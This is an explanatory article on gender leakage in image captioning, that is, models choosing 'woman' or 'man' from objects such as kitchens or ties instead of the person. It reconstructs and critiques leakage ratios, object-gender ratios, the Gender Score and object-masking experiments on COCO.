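# Gender leakage in image captioning: when objects decide the gender word

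## What is gender leakage in image captioning?

An image captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence describing it. Researchers call it gender leakage when the model writes "woman" or "man" because of an object in the scene rather than the person's appearance. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a person at a kitchen counter, back to the camera, and writes "a woman preparing food". The model may have chosen "woman" because of the person's hair, shoulders and clothes, or because of the counter and the food, which would be gender leakage.

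In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) cited helping visually impaired people as one reason to build captioning models. A reader who relies on the caption can't tell where its gender word came from, and often a sighted reader can't either.

### How a captioning model arrives at a gender word

The model that Vinyals and colleagues built joins two neural networks. The first reduces the photograph to a list of numbers of fixed length. The second produces text. It receives the list, then a marker that opens the sentence, and computes a probability for every word in its dictionary. The system picks a word, feeds it back in and computes a new set of probabilities for the next position, and so on until it picks a marker that ends the sentence. For an image I and a caption S made up of the words S1 to SN, the probability of the whole caption is a product:

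p(S | I) = p(S1 | I) × p(S2 | I, S1) × … × p(SN | I, S1, …, SN−1)

Training adjusts the text network and the last layer of the image network to maximize the probability of the captions people wrote for the training images. This objective does not restrict which part of the image the model uses to predict a word. If a kitchen counter helps predict that someone wrote "woman", training reinforces the use of the counter just as it reinforces the use of the person in the image. The counter is then a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but is not what the model is meant to learn.

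In the caption "a woman preparing food", the gender word comes second, so its probability is p(woman | I, "a"), where I is the whole photograph. The calculation includes tiles and saucepans along with hair and shoulders, and no step separates them. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that assigns "woman" a probability of 0.5, "person" 0.3 and "man" 0.2. A system that picks the most probable word writes "woman", and the caption doesn't show that the other two words had a combined probability of 0.5.

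The gender word also depends on the words before it in the caption. Had the caption begun "a kitchen with a", the probability of the gender word would have been conditioned on the word "kitchen" as well as on the kitchen in the image. In one test in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) give a model a photograph of someone at work and the opening of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and compare the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Later words can also affect the choice. Vinyals and colleagues kept the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step instead of committing to one word at a time, so "a woman" can be chosen over "a man" partly because probable words follow it.

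Much recent work uses vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Captioning is one of their many uses. Qwen (2025), the developer of Qwen3-VL, describes the model as a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding version, the encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which go into the language model's context just as the vectors for words do. The language model then writes its answer word by word. It receives the patches that show the person separately from those that show the counter, rather than one summary of the photograph, but the probability of each gender word still depends on all the patches and on the text so far. The language model has also learned from text before it receives any images, so it may bring associations between women and kitchens that it did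 not learn from photographs.

### COCO, its captions and its surplus of men

Most of the research uses COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how the captions were collected. The photographs are from the website Flickr, where the collectors searched for pairs of object categories and types of scene to find objects in their natural surroundings. Paid online workers then wrote five captions for each image, producing 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images. Their instructions, which don't mention gender, were to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, not give people proper names and write at least eight words.

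Burns and colleagues count more than 200,000 words for people in the training captions, over half of them gendered. They also observe that the workers who wrote the captions state a gender even when the image cannot confirm it. For example, workers may call a snowboarder a "man" although nothing visible shows the person's gender. So some of the captions that a model learns to reproduce already contain a gender word that a worker inferred from the scene.

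COCO shows more men than women, but the ratio depends on how gender is labeled. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Jieyu Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used the captions. They labeled an image "man" if at least one of its five captions contained that word and none contained "woman", did the reverse for "woman", and dropped images with both words. In a set made by this rule, Burns and colleagues report roughly three images of men for every image of a woman. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Dora Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) instead had three workers look at the photographs and judge each of 28,315 people in COCO's validation images, with the option to answer "unsure". The labels were 47.4% male, 23.7% female and 26.6% unsure, which is about two men for every woman.

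Both ratios are valid. The larger is based on what caption writers chose to write, and the smaller on what onlookers thought they could see. Dora Zhao and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label on 5,413 images that had a label from their captions. The new labels agreed with the caption labels on 66.3% of these images and contradicted them on only 1.4%. For the remaining 32.3%, the workers' answers gave no reliable single gender, for instance because the person was too small or because the image showed people of different genders. The caption labels were therefore more definite than the picture justifies about a third of the time.

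Researchers identify the gender in a model's caption by matching its words against a list of gender words. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues used only "man" and "woman". Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, use a list that also has family words, pronouns and occupations such as "waitress" and "policeman". Xiang and colleagues use similar lists, with "pregnant" and "bride" for women and "dude" and "groom" for men, and treat "person" and "child" as neutral. The method is crude (matching "queen" alone would count "a queen size bed" as mentioning a woman), and the scoring rules matter as much as the words. For images of a single person, Xiang and colleagues count a caption as an error if it states the wrong gender or both genders, and as correct if it states none, so a model that always wrote "person" would make no errors.

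Most of these studies use two gender labels, "woman" and "man", which onlookers assigned without asking the people in the photographs. The labels therefore describe how onlookers perceived a person's gender. Burns and colleagues stress that they classify outward appearance, not biological sex or gender identity. Dora Zhao and colleagues found that annotators disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces and people who do not fit gender stereotypes, such as a woman with short hair.

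### Right for the wrong reasons

In object-driven leakage, a captioning model bases the gender word on an object cue rather than person evidence. Person evidence is what the image shows of the person's own appearance. An object cue is any other thing or setting in the image that is statistically associated with one gender. For example, Hirota and colleagues find that in COCO's training captions, "kitchen" appears with words for women about twice as often as with words for men. The two kinds of evidence can overlap. Burns and colleagues include the tie among the objects associated with men, but a tie is also part of its wearer's appearance.

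If the person in the kitchen photograph is a woman and the model wrote "woman" because of her hair and build, the caption is correct and nothing has leaked. If the person is a man and the model wrote "woman" because of the counter, the caption is wrong, and anyone who knows him can see the error. Leakage is harder to spot when the person is a woman and the model wrote "woman" because of the counter. The caption is correct, but the model would have written the same about a man standing in the same place.

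Burns and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reasons and illustrate it with two photographs, each overlaid with a heat map of the regions that most influenced the choice of gender word. In the first, an ordinary captioning model gets the gender wrong, presumably because of a laptop. In the second, it gets the gender right, but the most influential region is again not the person. They consider both captions unacceptable.

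Accuracy only measures whether the gender word matches the label, so it does not distinguish a correct word based on the person from a correct word based on an object. According to Hirota and colleagues, more than 90% of the skateboards in COCO that appear with a man or a woman appear with a man. A model that wrote "man" whenever the image contained a skateboard would therefore be right more than nine times out of ten on images like these. A model that relied only on the rider's appearance and misread a few riders could get the same score, but all of the first model's errors would be on women. The stronger the association between an object and a gender, the more accurate a model that relies on the object will be, so accuracy is least useful for detecting leakage where the association is strongest.

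Balancing the number of women and men in the test helps somewhat. Burns and colleagues tested a standard captioning model on images with COCO's surplus of men, and it gave the wrong gender in 12.83% of cases. On 500 images of women and 500 of men, the same model's error rate rose to 19.30%, so its accuracy on the first set had depended partly on the surplus of men. The comparison doesn't establish whether the errors came from objects or from a general tendency to write "man". Not every wrong gender word is leakage, since a model can also misread the person. Hirota and colleagues use the error rate but concede that it misses correct predictions based on context, and they would like a measure designed specifically for leakage.

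### Two directions of influence

In the cases so far, the scene influences the gender word. Hirota and colleagues distinguish this from the opposite effect, in which the person's gender changes what the model writes about everything else. In two of their examples, a captioning model got the gender word right but made a mistake elsewhere in the caption. It wrote "a young boy holding a baseball bat" when the child was holding a plastic frisbee, and it described a man as wearing a suit when "jacket" was the better word. In COCO's training set, "suit" appears with men 82% of the time.

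Captioning models write one word at a time, which makes this kind of error easy. Once "boy" is in the caption, the model conditions every later word on it, so words that often appear near "boy" in the training captions become more likely. The person's appearance in the image can have the same effect even without the word. The distinction matters in practice because reducing one influence can strengthen the other. Hirota and colleagues report that pushing a model to take gender from the person led to fewer wrong gender words but more stereotyped descriptions.

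"Leakage" has a technical meaning for each direction. For the first, *Women Wearing Lipstick* (Sabir and Padró, 2023) measures object-driven leakage with a leakage ratio, which is the number of captions in which a model writes a gender divided by the number in which human annotators do. For the second, *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) bases its LIC score on classifier leakage, which is how well a separate classifier can guess the gender from a caption whose gender words are hidden.

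## How is leakage measured against human captions, and what does the figure show?

Sabir and Padró report the leakage ratio in a table of results. Most of the table covers their Gender Score, which estimates how closely the gender in a caption goes with the objects in the image. Two more columns, one for men and one for women, are headed "Leakage". In the note under the table, Sabir and Padró describe leakage as "a comparison between human-annotated caption and the classifier output", where an object linked to one gender affects the gender that the model predicts. Their example is associating women with food. The "classifier" is presumably the captioning model, since the columns have one row for each of the seven models they tested. The paper appears to give no formula for the two columns, so readers have to infer what they measure from the numbers.

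### Seven captioning models and five annotators

Sabir and Padró compared the models on 5,000 COCO images, the test part of the Karpathy split, a widely used division of the dataset. The models range from a Transformer, a network design from 2017, to BLIP-2, a 2023 model that writes its captions with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. For the human reference, they averaged over each image's five human captions.

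The row for the human captions contains two counts, 930 for men and 291 for women. The Transformer's row has 0.85 and 1.40 in the leakage columns. In a separate table, Sabir and Padró count how often each model's captions mention a man or a woman, and for the Transformer the counts are 792 and 408. Dividing these by the human counts gives the leakage figures:

men: 792 / 930 = 0.85

women: 408 / 291 = 1.40

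The definition of the leakage ratio given earlier is therefore reconstructed from the printed numbers, and Sabir and Padró do not state it. The table below applies it to all seven models.

| Captions by | Men | Women | Ratio for men: printed (recomputed) | Ratio for women: printed (recomputed) | Women's share of gendered captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 930 | 291 | | | 24% |
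| Transformer | 792 | 408 | 0.85 (0.85) | 1.40 (1.40) | 34% |
| AoANet | 770 | 368 | 0.82 (0.83) | 1.29 (1.26) | 32% |
| ViLBERT | 702 | 311 | 0.75 (0.75) | 1.06 (1.07) | 31% |
| Oscar | 845 | 409 | 0.93 (0.91) | 1.40 (1.41) | 33% |
| BLIP | 775 | 385 | 0.83 (0.83) | 1.32 (1.32) | 33% |
| TraCLIPS-Reward | 769 | 381 | 0.82 (0.83) | 1.30 (1.31) | 33% |
| BLIP-2 | 695 | 356 | 0.73 (0.75) | 1.22 (1.22) | 34% |

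Eleven of the fourteen printed ratios match the recomputed ones exactly if the latter are truncated to two decimals instead of rounded. Sabir and Padró seem to truncate elsewhere too, since they print AoANet's split between men and women as 0.67 and 0.32, which add up to 0.99. The other three ratios, AoANet's for women and those of Oscar and BLIP-2 for men, differ from the recomputed values by less than 0.03. Differences this small suggest slips or a slightly different set of captions rather than a different formula.

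The original table also supports the reconstruction. It lists the models twice, once for each of two methods of scoring how closely objects and genders are associated, and the leakage columns are identical. If the leakage figure depended on the objects, it would probably have changed with the scoring method. The unit of counting is less certain, because Sabir and Padró describe their counts as pairs of an object and a gender. A caption may therefore have counted only if it included a recognized object.

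At face value, the ratios mean that captions from all seven models mention men less often, and women more often, than the annotators' captions do. The Transformer is the clearest case because its total hardly changes. Its captions state a gender 1,200 times, compared with 1,221 for the annotators' captions, but they mention 138 fewer men and 117 more women. The model appears to have described somewhat more than a hundred men as women, and an association between women and food could be one cause.

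For the other models, the total number of gendered captions also changes, which makes the ratios harder to compare. Women make up 34% of the gendered captions of both BLIP-2 and the Transformer. BLIP-2's ratio for women is lower, 1.22 against 1.40, only because it produces fewer gendered captions, 1,051 against 1,200. ViLBERT comes closest to the annotators, with a ratio of 1.06 for women, but it also produces the fewest gendered captions, and women's share of them is still 31% against the annotators' 24%. A model can lower its ratio for women to 1 just by writing "person" more often, even if women's share of its gendered captions stays the same.

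### Same ratio, different errors

A small invented example shows how little the ratio reveals about objects. Take 100 photographs of one person each, 30 of women and 70 of men. Forty of the photographs contain food, and 25 of those show men. The annotators state everyone's gender correctly, and three models then caption the same photographs:

- Model A writes "woman" for 12 of the men with food, because of the food, and gets everyone else right.
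- Model B writes "woman" for 12 men who have long hair and no food near them, because it misreads their hair. It gets everyone else right.
- Model C makes the same errors as model A and also writes "man" for 12 women, because they are holding skateboards.

| Model | "Woman" captions | "Man" captions | Ratio for women | Ratio for men | Wrong gender words | Wrong because of an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
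| A | 42 | 58 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 42 | 58 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 24 | 24 |

Models A and B have the same ratios, close to the Transformer's, although only model A associates women with food. Model C makes twice as many errors as either of them, all because of objects, but its ratios are perfect because the errors in one direction cancel those in the other. A ratio of 1.40 could therefore come from a model that describes men as women whenever they stand near food, or from one that never does. The calculation doesn't identify any objects, so even making the claim about food plausible would require separate counts for images with and without food.

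The ratio can also rise when the model makes no errors. Suppose ten photographs show women, and for each one three annotators write "woman" and two write "person". The average annotator mentions a woman six times. A model trained on such captions that always picks the most probable word will write "woman" all ten times. Every caption is correct, but the ratio is 10 / 6, or 1.67, because the human average includes the annotators who chose a neutral word.

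Neutral words alone can't explain the seven models' results, though, because they would raise the ratio for men too, and should raise it more than for women. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) compared COCO training images of one person in which at least four of the five captions state the same gender and none states the other. One annotator used a neutral word in 39% of these images of men (3,199 of 8,257) and 31% of those of women (1,345 of 4,357). Since the seven ratios for men are all below 1, something else must have lowered the models' count of men. The models may have called men women, or written "person" where annotators wrote "man", which is not an error. The published totals don't show how much each contributed.

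### How annotators decide on a gender

If a model reproduces the annotators' gender words exactly, its ratio is 1, even where the annotators guessed. Bhargava found many COCO images where they seem to have guessed. For one blurred photograph of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three captions use "man" and two use "person", although nothing in the image shows the rider's gender. Another photograph shows only a small part of a person playing a video game, and three captions again use "man". For a photograph of someone curled up in bed under a blanket, two captions use "woman", one uses "girl" and two use "child".

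Agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they could see the person's gender, because they may share an expectation about who rides motorcycles. A captioning model trained on their captions can learn the same expectation and write "man" for the same rider. In that case both have inferred gender from an object, and the ratio shows no difference between them. At best, the ratio can detect leakage beyond what the human captions contain.

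Annotators sometimes guess different genders for the same person. For example, a distant snowboarder with a hidden face is a woman in two captions, a man in two others and just "a snowboarder" in the fifth. Bhargava counted such contradictions among COCO's 118,288 training images, using only images whose captions all describe a single person with exactly one word from a fixed list. The counts total 615 images. In 77 of them, four captions refer to a woman and one to a man, and in 47 it is the other way round.

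More images of women than of men have a lone dissenter, even though COCO contains fewer women. The difference is larger relative to the number of images on which all five annotators state the same gender (3,012 of women and 5,058 of men), at about 2.5% for women and 0.9% for men. Bhargava infers that annotators mistake women for men more often than the reverse, perhaps because they see so many men that they expect one. This inference depends on the four annotators who agree being right, which is a reasonable assumption for a clear photograph but a doubtful one for the motorcyclist. Still, some of the mistakes are plain. In one photograph a woman in a wetsuit walks along a beach with a surfboard and a dog, and two of the five captions call her a man.

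Annotators openly contradict each other on only 615 images, compared with more than 8,000 on which all five agree. The guesses they share are a bigger weakness of human captions, but nobody has counted them. Bhargava explains that counting them would require first separating out the images in which gender can't be seen, which is difficult, and reports only an impression that "man" is by far the more common guess. If that is right, the 930 men in the human reference include some people whose gender nobody could see. A model that wrote "person" for them would get a ratio below 1 for men, even though its captions would be better than the annotators'.

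### Turning five captions into one label

To judge whether a caption has the wrong gender, researchers need one gender label for each image. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2021) derived these labels from the human captions. Like Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, they labeled an image if at least one caption was gendered and no other caption contradicted it. They kept only images of one person and used a longer list of gender words than Zhao's group did, including "girl", "wife" and "boyfriend" as well as "woman" and "man". "Woman" and "man" account for more than 60% of all the gender words in COCO.

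They also had three evaluators check 400 labeled images, 200 for each gender. The evaluators could answer "women", "men" or both, or discard an image if it showed nobody or if the gender was indistinguishable. The majority verdict confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men. In most of the failures, the evidence of gender was vague or covered up, and Tang and colleagues think the caption writers relied on context or stereotypes. In their example, someone on a windy slope is too wrapped up for their gender to be seen. Three captions are gender-neutral ("explorer or adventurer", "snowboarder" and "person with a mask on"), and two use "man". A single "man" would have been enough for the label "men", but the evaluators discarded the image.

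This agreement is much higher than the two-thirds that Dora Zhao and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably arises because Tang and colleagues removed all images of more than one person.

Caption labels also miss many images. Annotators in Dora Zhao and colleagues' study agreed on one gender for 10,780 images, but the older caption labels were correct for only 3,591 of these. Since the two sets of labels almost never conflicted, nearly all the remaining images must have had no caption label. Two annotators of the same gender disagreed about a photograph almost exactly as often as two of different genders.

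The labeling rule affects the leakage ratio by changing how many women are counted in the human captions. Sabir and Padró's reference has 291 women in the 5,000 test images. From the same images, Bhargava obtained 312 images of women by requiring that all the captions describe one person, that none mention a man and that most agree on the gender. Tang and colleagues required only one caption with a word for women and found at least 500. Dividing the Transformer's 408 mentions of women by 500 gives 0.82, whereas dividing by 291 gave 1.40. The comparison is rough because the 408 may include images of several people, which Tang and colleagues left out. But it shows that the choice of reference can change whether a model seems to write "woman" too often or too rarely.

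### Why use human captions at all?

Despite these faults, it is useful to compare a captioning model with human captions because the model learned from captions like these. A difference between its gender words and the annotators' shows what the model has added to the bias in its data. If annotators mention women in 24% of their gendered captions and a model does so in 34%, the extra ten points did not come from the annotators' overall habits, as long as the two counts are comparable.

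Captions also show whether people thought the gender worth mentioning, which can't be learned from annotators who are asked to choose between "male" and "female". Bhargava argues that a captioning model should mention gender when it is visible because people usually do, and rejects removing gender from captions altogether.

The other ways of labeling gender are expensive or don't work well on COCO. Dora Zhao and colleagues paid for about 85,000 judgments, whereas COCO already comes with captions. Software that recognizes gender from faces is of little use because many people in COCO have no clearly visible face. Bhargava tried one such system, and it could not detect a face in most images.

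Human captions are a good reference when a person is clearly visible. They are least reliable when the person is small, covered up or partly outside the frame. Those are also the images in which a model is most likely to rely on objects to choose the gender word.

### Comparing captions image by image

Most of the ratio's problems come from adding up the captions before comparing them. Comparing each model caption with the human captions of the same image avoids this and requires no new data. Bhargava made this comparison for a convolutional captioning model on 1,046 test images that each show one person. For 134 of these images, at least four annotators had used a neutral word. The published counts below omit two of the images.

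| Gender in the human captions | Images | Model writes a male word | Model writes a female word | Model writes "person", "people" or similar | Model mentions nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 600 | 482 | 26 | 56 | 35 |
| Female | 312 | 74 | 197 | 26 | 14 |
| Neutral | 134 | 55 | 11 | 52 | 16 |

The model wrote a male word for 611 images, and the human captions indicate a man in 600, so its ratio for men is 1.02, close to the ideal of 1. The ratio is this close because two kinds of error nearly cancel, as they did for the invented model C. The model used 129 of its 611 male words for people whom the annotators had described as women or in neutral terms, and it wrote no male word for 118 of the 600 men.

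The ratio for women is 234 / 312, or 0.75. All seven of Sabir and Padró's ratios for women are above 1, although both studies took their images from the same 5,000. Bhargava used a different model and a stricter selection, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they mean 1.40 can't be applied to captioning models in general. The table also shows that the model described 24% of the women as men and only 4% of the men as women.

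Tang and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They selected 500 images of women and 500 of men from the same test images so that each type of object appeared about equally often with each gender. They then tested seven captioning models, four of them in two versions. On average, the models described 16.7% of the women as men and 7.7% of the men as women. One model, AdaptAtt, used a male word for 26.8% of the women and 75.7% of the men, so its ratio for men would be 1.03.

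A model can have these error rates and still have a ratio above 1 for women if the set contains many more men. With three men for every woman, 7.7% of the men is more people than 16.7% of the women. At these rates, a model would mislabel about 72 of the 930 men in Sabir and Padró's reference as women, and about 49 of the 291 women as men. It would then write "woman" too often overall, even though a woman was more than twice as likely as a man to get the wrong word. The net gain of 23 would raise the ratio for women only to about 1.08, so errors at these rates could account for only a small part of the 1.40 ratio.

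Burns and colleagues therefore report both the error rate for individual images and how far the ratio of "woman" captions to "man" captions departs from the ratio in the human captions. This difference was 0.14 for their standard model. It reflects how a collection of captions portrays men and women overall, and only the error rate concerns the person in the photograph.

The usual scores for caption quality also compare a model's captions with human ones, but they can't replace a measure of leakage. CIDEr, for example, measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with that of the human captions, and a wrong gender word is only one of about nine words in a caption. In Tang and colleagues' tests, AdaptAtt scored higher on CIDEr than a simpler model called FC (98.2 versus 95.8), but it described women as men almost twice as often.

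An image-by-image comparison could also include the objects. COCO already lists the objects in each image, so researchers could calculate how often a model describes men as women in images with and without food. In the invented example, the two models have identical leakage ratios, but model A makes this error for 12 of the 25 men pictured with food and none of the 45 without, while model B makes it for none of the 25 with food and 12 of the 45 without.

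The five human captions could also provide a standard for the error rate. Researchers could set aside one annotator's caption and compare both it and the model's caption with the other four. Bhargava's counts allow a rough estimate of the human rate. A lone "man" among four captions about a woman occurs in about 2.5% of the training images in question, so a given annotator is the dissenter in only about 0.5%. The convolutional model's 24% is far higher, even allowing for the difference between the two sets of images. Images for which most annotators chose a neutral word would need a separate count, because a gender word can't simply be right or wrong there.

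A higher error rate for men with food would not prove that the food caused the errors. Men in kitchens may more often have their backs to the camera or be half hidden behind a counter, so a model would get their gender wrong with or without the food. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the image and see whether the gender word changes.

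## Which objects push a caption towards "woman" or "man"?

The simplest way to look for object cues is to count how often each object appears with each gender. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues defined a gender ratio for this in 2017:

ratio towards men = c(object, man) / [c(object, man) + c(object, woman)]

Here c(object, man) is the number of images that contain the object and have the label "man". An object that appears in 60 images of men and 40 of women has a ratio of 0.60. A ratio of 0.50 means the object appears equally often with both, and a lower ratio means it appears more often with women.

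The formula also works for activities, and their main example is cooking. They trained a model on imSitu, a set of photographs labeled with the activity and who or what takes part in it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training set, but in only 16% of the trained model's output for new cooking images. The shift was larger for "serving", from 40% men to 12%. The abstract describes the cooking disparity as growing from 33% to 68%, which are the gaps between women's share and men's (roughly 66 minus 33 and 84 minus 16).

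The model chose a verb for the image and a noun for each role instead of writing a caption. It scored them together, so "cooking" could make "woman" more likely, and "woman" could make "cooking" more likely. The share of male cooks would fall if the model labeled men as women, but also if it failed to recognize cooking when a man was doing it. Both could easily happen, since the model got the verb and the noun for a role right only about 24% of the time. The result is good evidence that training can strengthen an association between an activity and a gender, but it doesn't establish that food or a kitchen determined the gender the model chose.

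### Ratios and COCO's surplus of men

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues also calculated the ratio for the 66 kinds of object that appear most often with people in COCO, and 86.6% of them leaned towards men. Tang and colleagues did the same for all 80 kinds of object that COCO labels. The average ratio was 0.65, and 90% of the objects appeared more often with men.

Nearly every object in COCO has a ratio that leans towards "man", mostly because the dataset has more men than women. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) labeled COCO's images from their captions in the same way as Jieyu Zhao's group, and 69.2% of the labels were male. An object unrelated to gender would therefore have a ratio of about 0.69, not 0.50. By that standard, the average object leans very slightly towards women.

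The choice of baseline matters most for kitchens. Sabir and Padró applied the ratio to captions from the seven models whose leakage ratios they reported, and published the results for four words. The last column below gives men's share of all object-gender pairs in each model's captions.

| Captions by | Skateboard | Kitchen | Motorcycle | Baseball | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
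| AoANet | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| ViLBERT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Oscar | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| TraCLIPS-Reward | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

All seven models associate skateboards and motorcycles with men. The ratio for baseball varies much more, from 0.50 to 0.97. TraCLIPS-Reward has the lowest ratio, but it may be based on few captions because the model tends to write "baseball player" instead of a gender word.

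The ratio for kitchen is close to even, between 0.47 and 0.58. None of these models writes "woman" for every image with a kitchen, since its ratio would then be near 0. But women make up 41% to 52% of the pairs with a kitchen and only about a third of the pairs overall, so in every model kitchen is still paired with women more than objects usually are. The association is weaker than the two-to-one lean towards women that Hirota and colleagues found in the human captions of COCO's training images, but the two counts cover different images and writers, so they need not match.

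A high ratio is not a sign of leakage in itself, since men do ride most of the skateboards in COCO.

The counts can show that objects carry enough information to serve as a shortcut. Meister and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicted each image's gender label using only a list of which of the 80 objects the image contained. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair of images, one of a woman and one of a man, in the right order. The classifier scored 75.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of a man, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears were among the strongest signs of a woman. Limiting the list to ten objects chosen at random still gave 58.0%.

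A second classifier, given only the image's average red, green and blue values, matched the 58.0% of the one given those ten objects. Meister and colleagues think this is because COCO shows many men on grassy sports fields and many women close up. An object's ratio can therefore come from the settings in which people photograph it. If a captioning model writes "man" for an image with a frisbee, it may be relying on the frisbee, the grass, the distance from the camera or the man himself.

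### The Gender Score

Sabir and Padró wanted a measure that would pick out only the strong associations between objects and genders. Their Gender Score starts from the probability of a caption with a particular gender word and raises it if the caption is similar in meaning to an object in the image:

score = P(g)^α, where α = [(1 − sim) / (1 + sim)]^(1 − P(c))

The starting probability, P(g), is the average probability that the language model GPT-2 gives to the caption's words. GPT-2 receives only the caption. Another text model, Sentence-BERT, measures sim, the similarity between the caption and the object's name. Image classifiers separate from the captioning model estimate P(c), the probability of the object.

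Suppose the caption is "a man riding a wave" and the object is a surfboard, with P(g) = 0.20, sim = 0.3 and P(c) = 0.5. Then:

(1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.538

α = 0.538^0.5 = 0.734

score = 0.20^0.734 = 0.31

The surfboard raises the score from 0.20 to 0.31. If "a woman riding a wave" has the same starting probability but a similarity of 0.2, its score is 0.27, and the surfboard counts as leaning towards men. At a similarity of 0, α is 1 and the score stays at 0.20. As the similarity approaches 1, α falls towards 0 and the score rises towards 1.

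The closer P(c) is to 1, the less the object changes the score. Sabir and Padró argue that very common objects can appear with anyone and so reveal little about gender. But they also describe P(c) as the classifier's confidence in recognizing the object, which is different from how common the object is. A skateboard in plain view is easier to recognize than a blurred one, but it is no less associated with men.

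The scores for the two genders are often nearly the same. For a caption about someone riding a wave, Sabir and Padró report 0.33 for "man" and 0.30 for "woman", and call this a strong relation. For someone holding an umbrella in the rain, the scores are 0.12 and 0.13, and for someone hitting a tennis ball they are equal.

They also turned the scores into ratios for the four words in the table above and found them close to the ratios from counting. For skateboards, the Gender Score gives ratios between 0.88 and 0.98. A single caption's scores for "man" and "woman" rarely differ that much, so the high ratios presumably come from adding up scores over many more captions about men than about women. If so, the two methods agree largely because both reflect the same caption counts.

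Even a large difference between the two scores would not show what the captioning model relied on, because the calculation takes only the caption from that model. If one model writes "a man riding a wave" because of the surfer's beard and another writes it because of the surfboard, their Gender Scores are identical. The score measures how closely text models associate a sentence with an object's name, an association they learned from other people's writing.

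In another test, Sabir and Padró hid the gender word in each caption and used the Gender Score to choose between "man" and "woman". The choice was "man" for 67% to 76% of the captions, depending on which captioning model had written them. With GPT-2's probabilities alone, and no information about the image, it was "man" for 70% to 80%. GPT-2 therefore already favored "man" without the objects, and adding them slightly reduced that preference.

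### Hiding the object

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, took the more direct route of changing the photograph. They hid one kind of object at a time and recorded what happened to the gender words. Their test covers 79 objects, which are COCO's 80 categories without "person", and ten models. Some are older captioning models that learned from COCO, and others are vision-language models such as LLaVA and GPT-4o. For each object, the procedure is as follows:

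1. SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, selects the 50 images that best match the object's name.
2. SigLIP then divides each image into small square patches and finds those that match the name unusually well. On average these are about 7% of the patches.
3. The program covers those patches. It tries seven ways of doing so, including blur, solid black and random noise, and keeps the one that best removes the object by SigLIP's own measure.
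4. The captioning model describes the original image and the altered one. For each caption, the program adds up the probabilities the model gave to the male words it wrote and subtracts those of the female words.
5. The program subtracts the result for the altered image from the result for the original. It averages these differences over the 50 images and divides the average by their standard deviation, which lowers the score of objects with erratic results.

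A positive score means that the object pushed the captions towards "man". Suppose a model writes "a man" with a probability of 0.8 for a photograph with a tie, and the probability drops to 0.6 when the tie is covered. The difference is 0.2. If the model had instead switched to "a woman" with a probability of 0.5, the difference would have been 0.8 − (−0.5) = 1.3, because probabilities for "a woman" count as negative. The score averages both kinds of change, so a positive score may come from a few captions in which the word changed or from many in which only the probability changed.

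The procedure also leaves out captions with no gender word. That may remove some of the most interesting cases, in which a model writes "man" when the tie is visible and "person" when it isn't.

For each model, Tokas and colleagues ranked the 79 objects and took the 20 that pushed captions most strongly towards male words and the 20 that pushed them most strongly towards female words. They then counted how many models had each object in their top 20. These were the most frequent:

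| Towards male words | Models (of 10) | Towards female words | Models (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 9 | Cake | 7 |
| Toaster | 8 | Hair dryer | 6 |
| Backpack | 7 | Teddy bear | 6 |
| Sandwich | 7 | Carrot | 6 |
| Bottle | 6 | Umbrella | 6 |

Three of these objects, the tie, the hair dryer and the teddy bear, were also among the best clues to gender for the classifier that was given only lists of objects. The tie is the best-supported object cue so far because there is a third piece of evidence for it. Tang and colleagues show a photograph of a woman in a tie whom an ordinary captioning model describes as a man, with a heat map that places the model's attention on the tie.

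### How far to trust the lists

The table counts models and doesn't give effect sizes. An object can be in a model's top 20 because covering it often changes the gender word, or because covering it shifts the probabilities slightly more than covering most of the other 59 objects does. Every model has a top 20, even if no object has much effect.

Some of the agreement between models could also be luck. If each model's top 20 were chosen randomly and independently, an object would have about a 25% chance (20/79) of being in any one model's list and about a 2% chance of being in at least six of the ten. With 79 objects, one or two would be expected to reach six lists by chance in each direction. The expected number reaching seven is only about 0.3.

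Four objects in the male column reached at least seven, far more than chance would produce. In the female column, only cake did. The other four are at six, and we would expect one or two objects to reach six by chance, so carrot or umbrella could easily be one of them. Chance is less likely to explain the whole female column, because five objects reached at least six.

This calculation assumes that the ten models are independent, but they are not. Most of them were trained on COCO's captions, so they may share a real bias. They were also given the same 50 photographs of each object with the same patches covered, so anything odd about the toaster photographs will affect all ten models.

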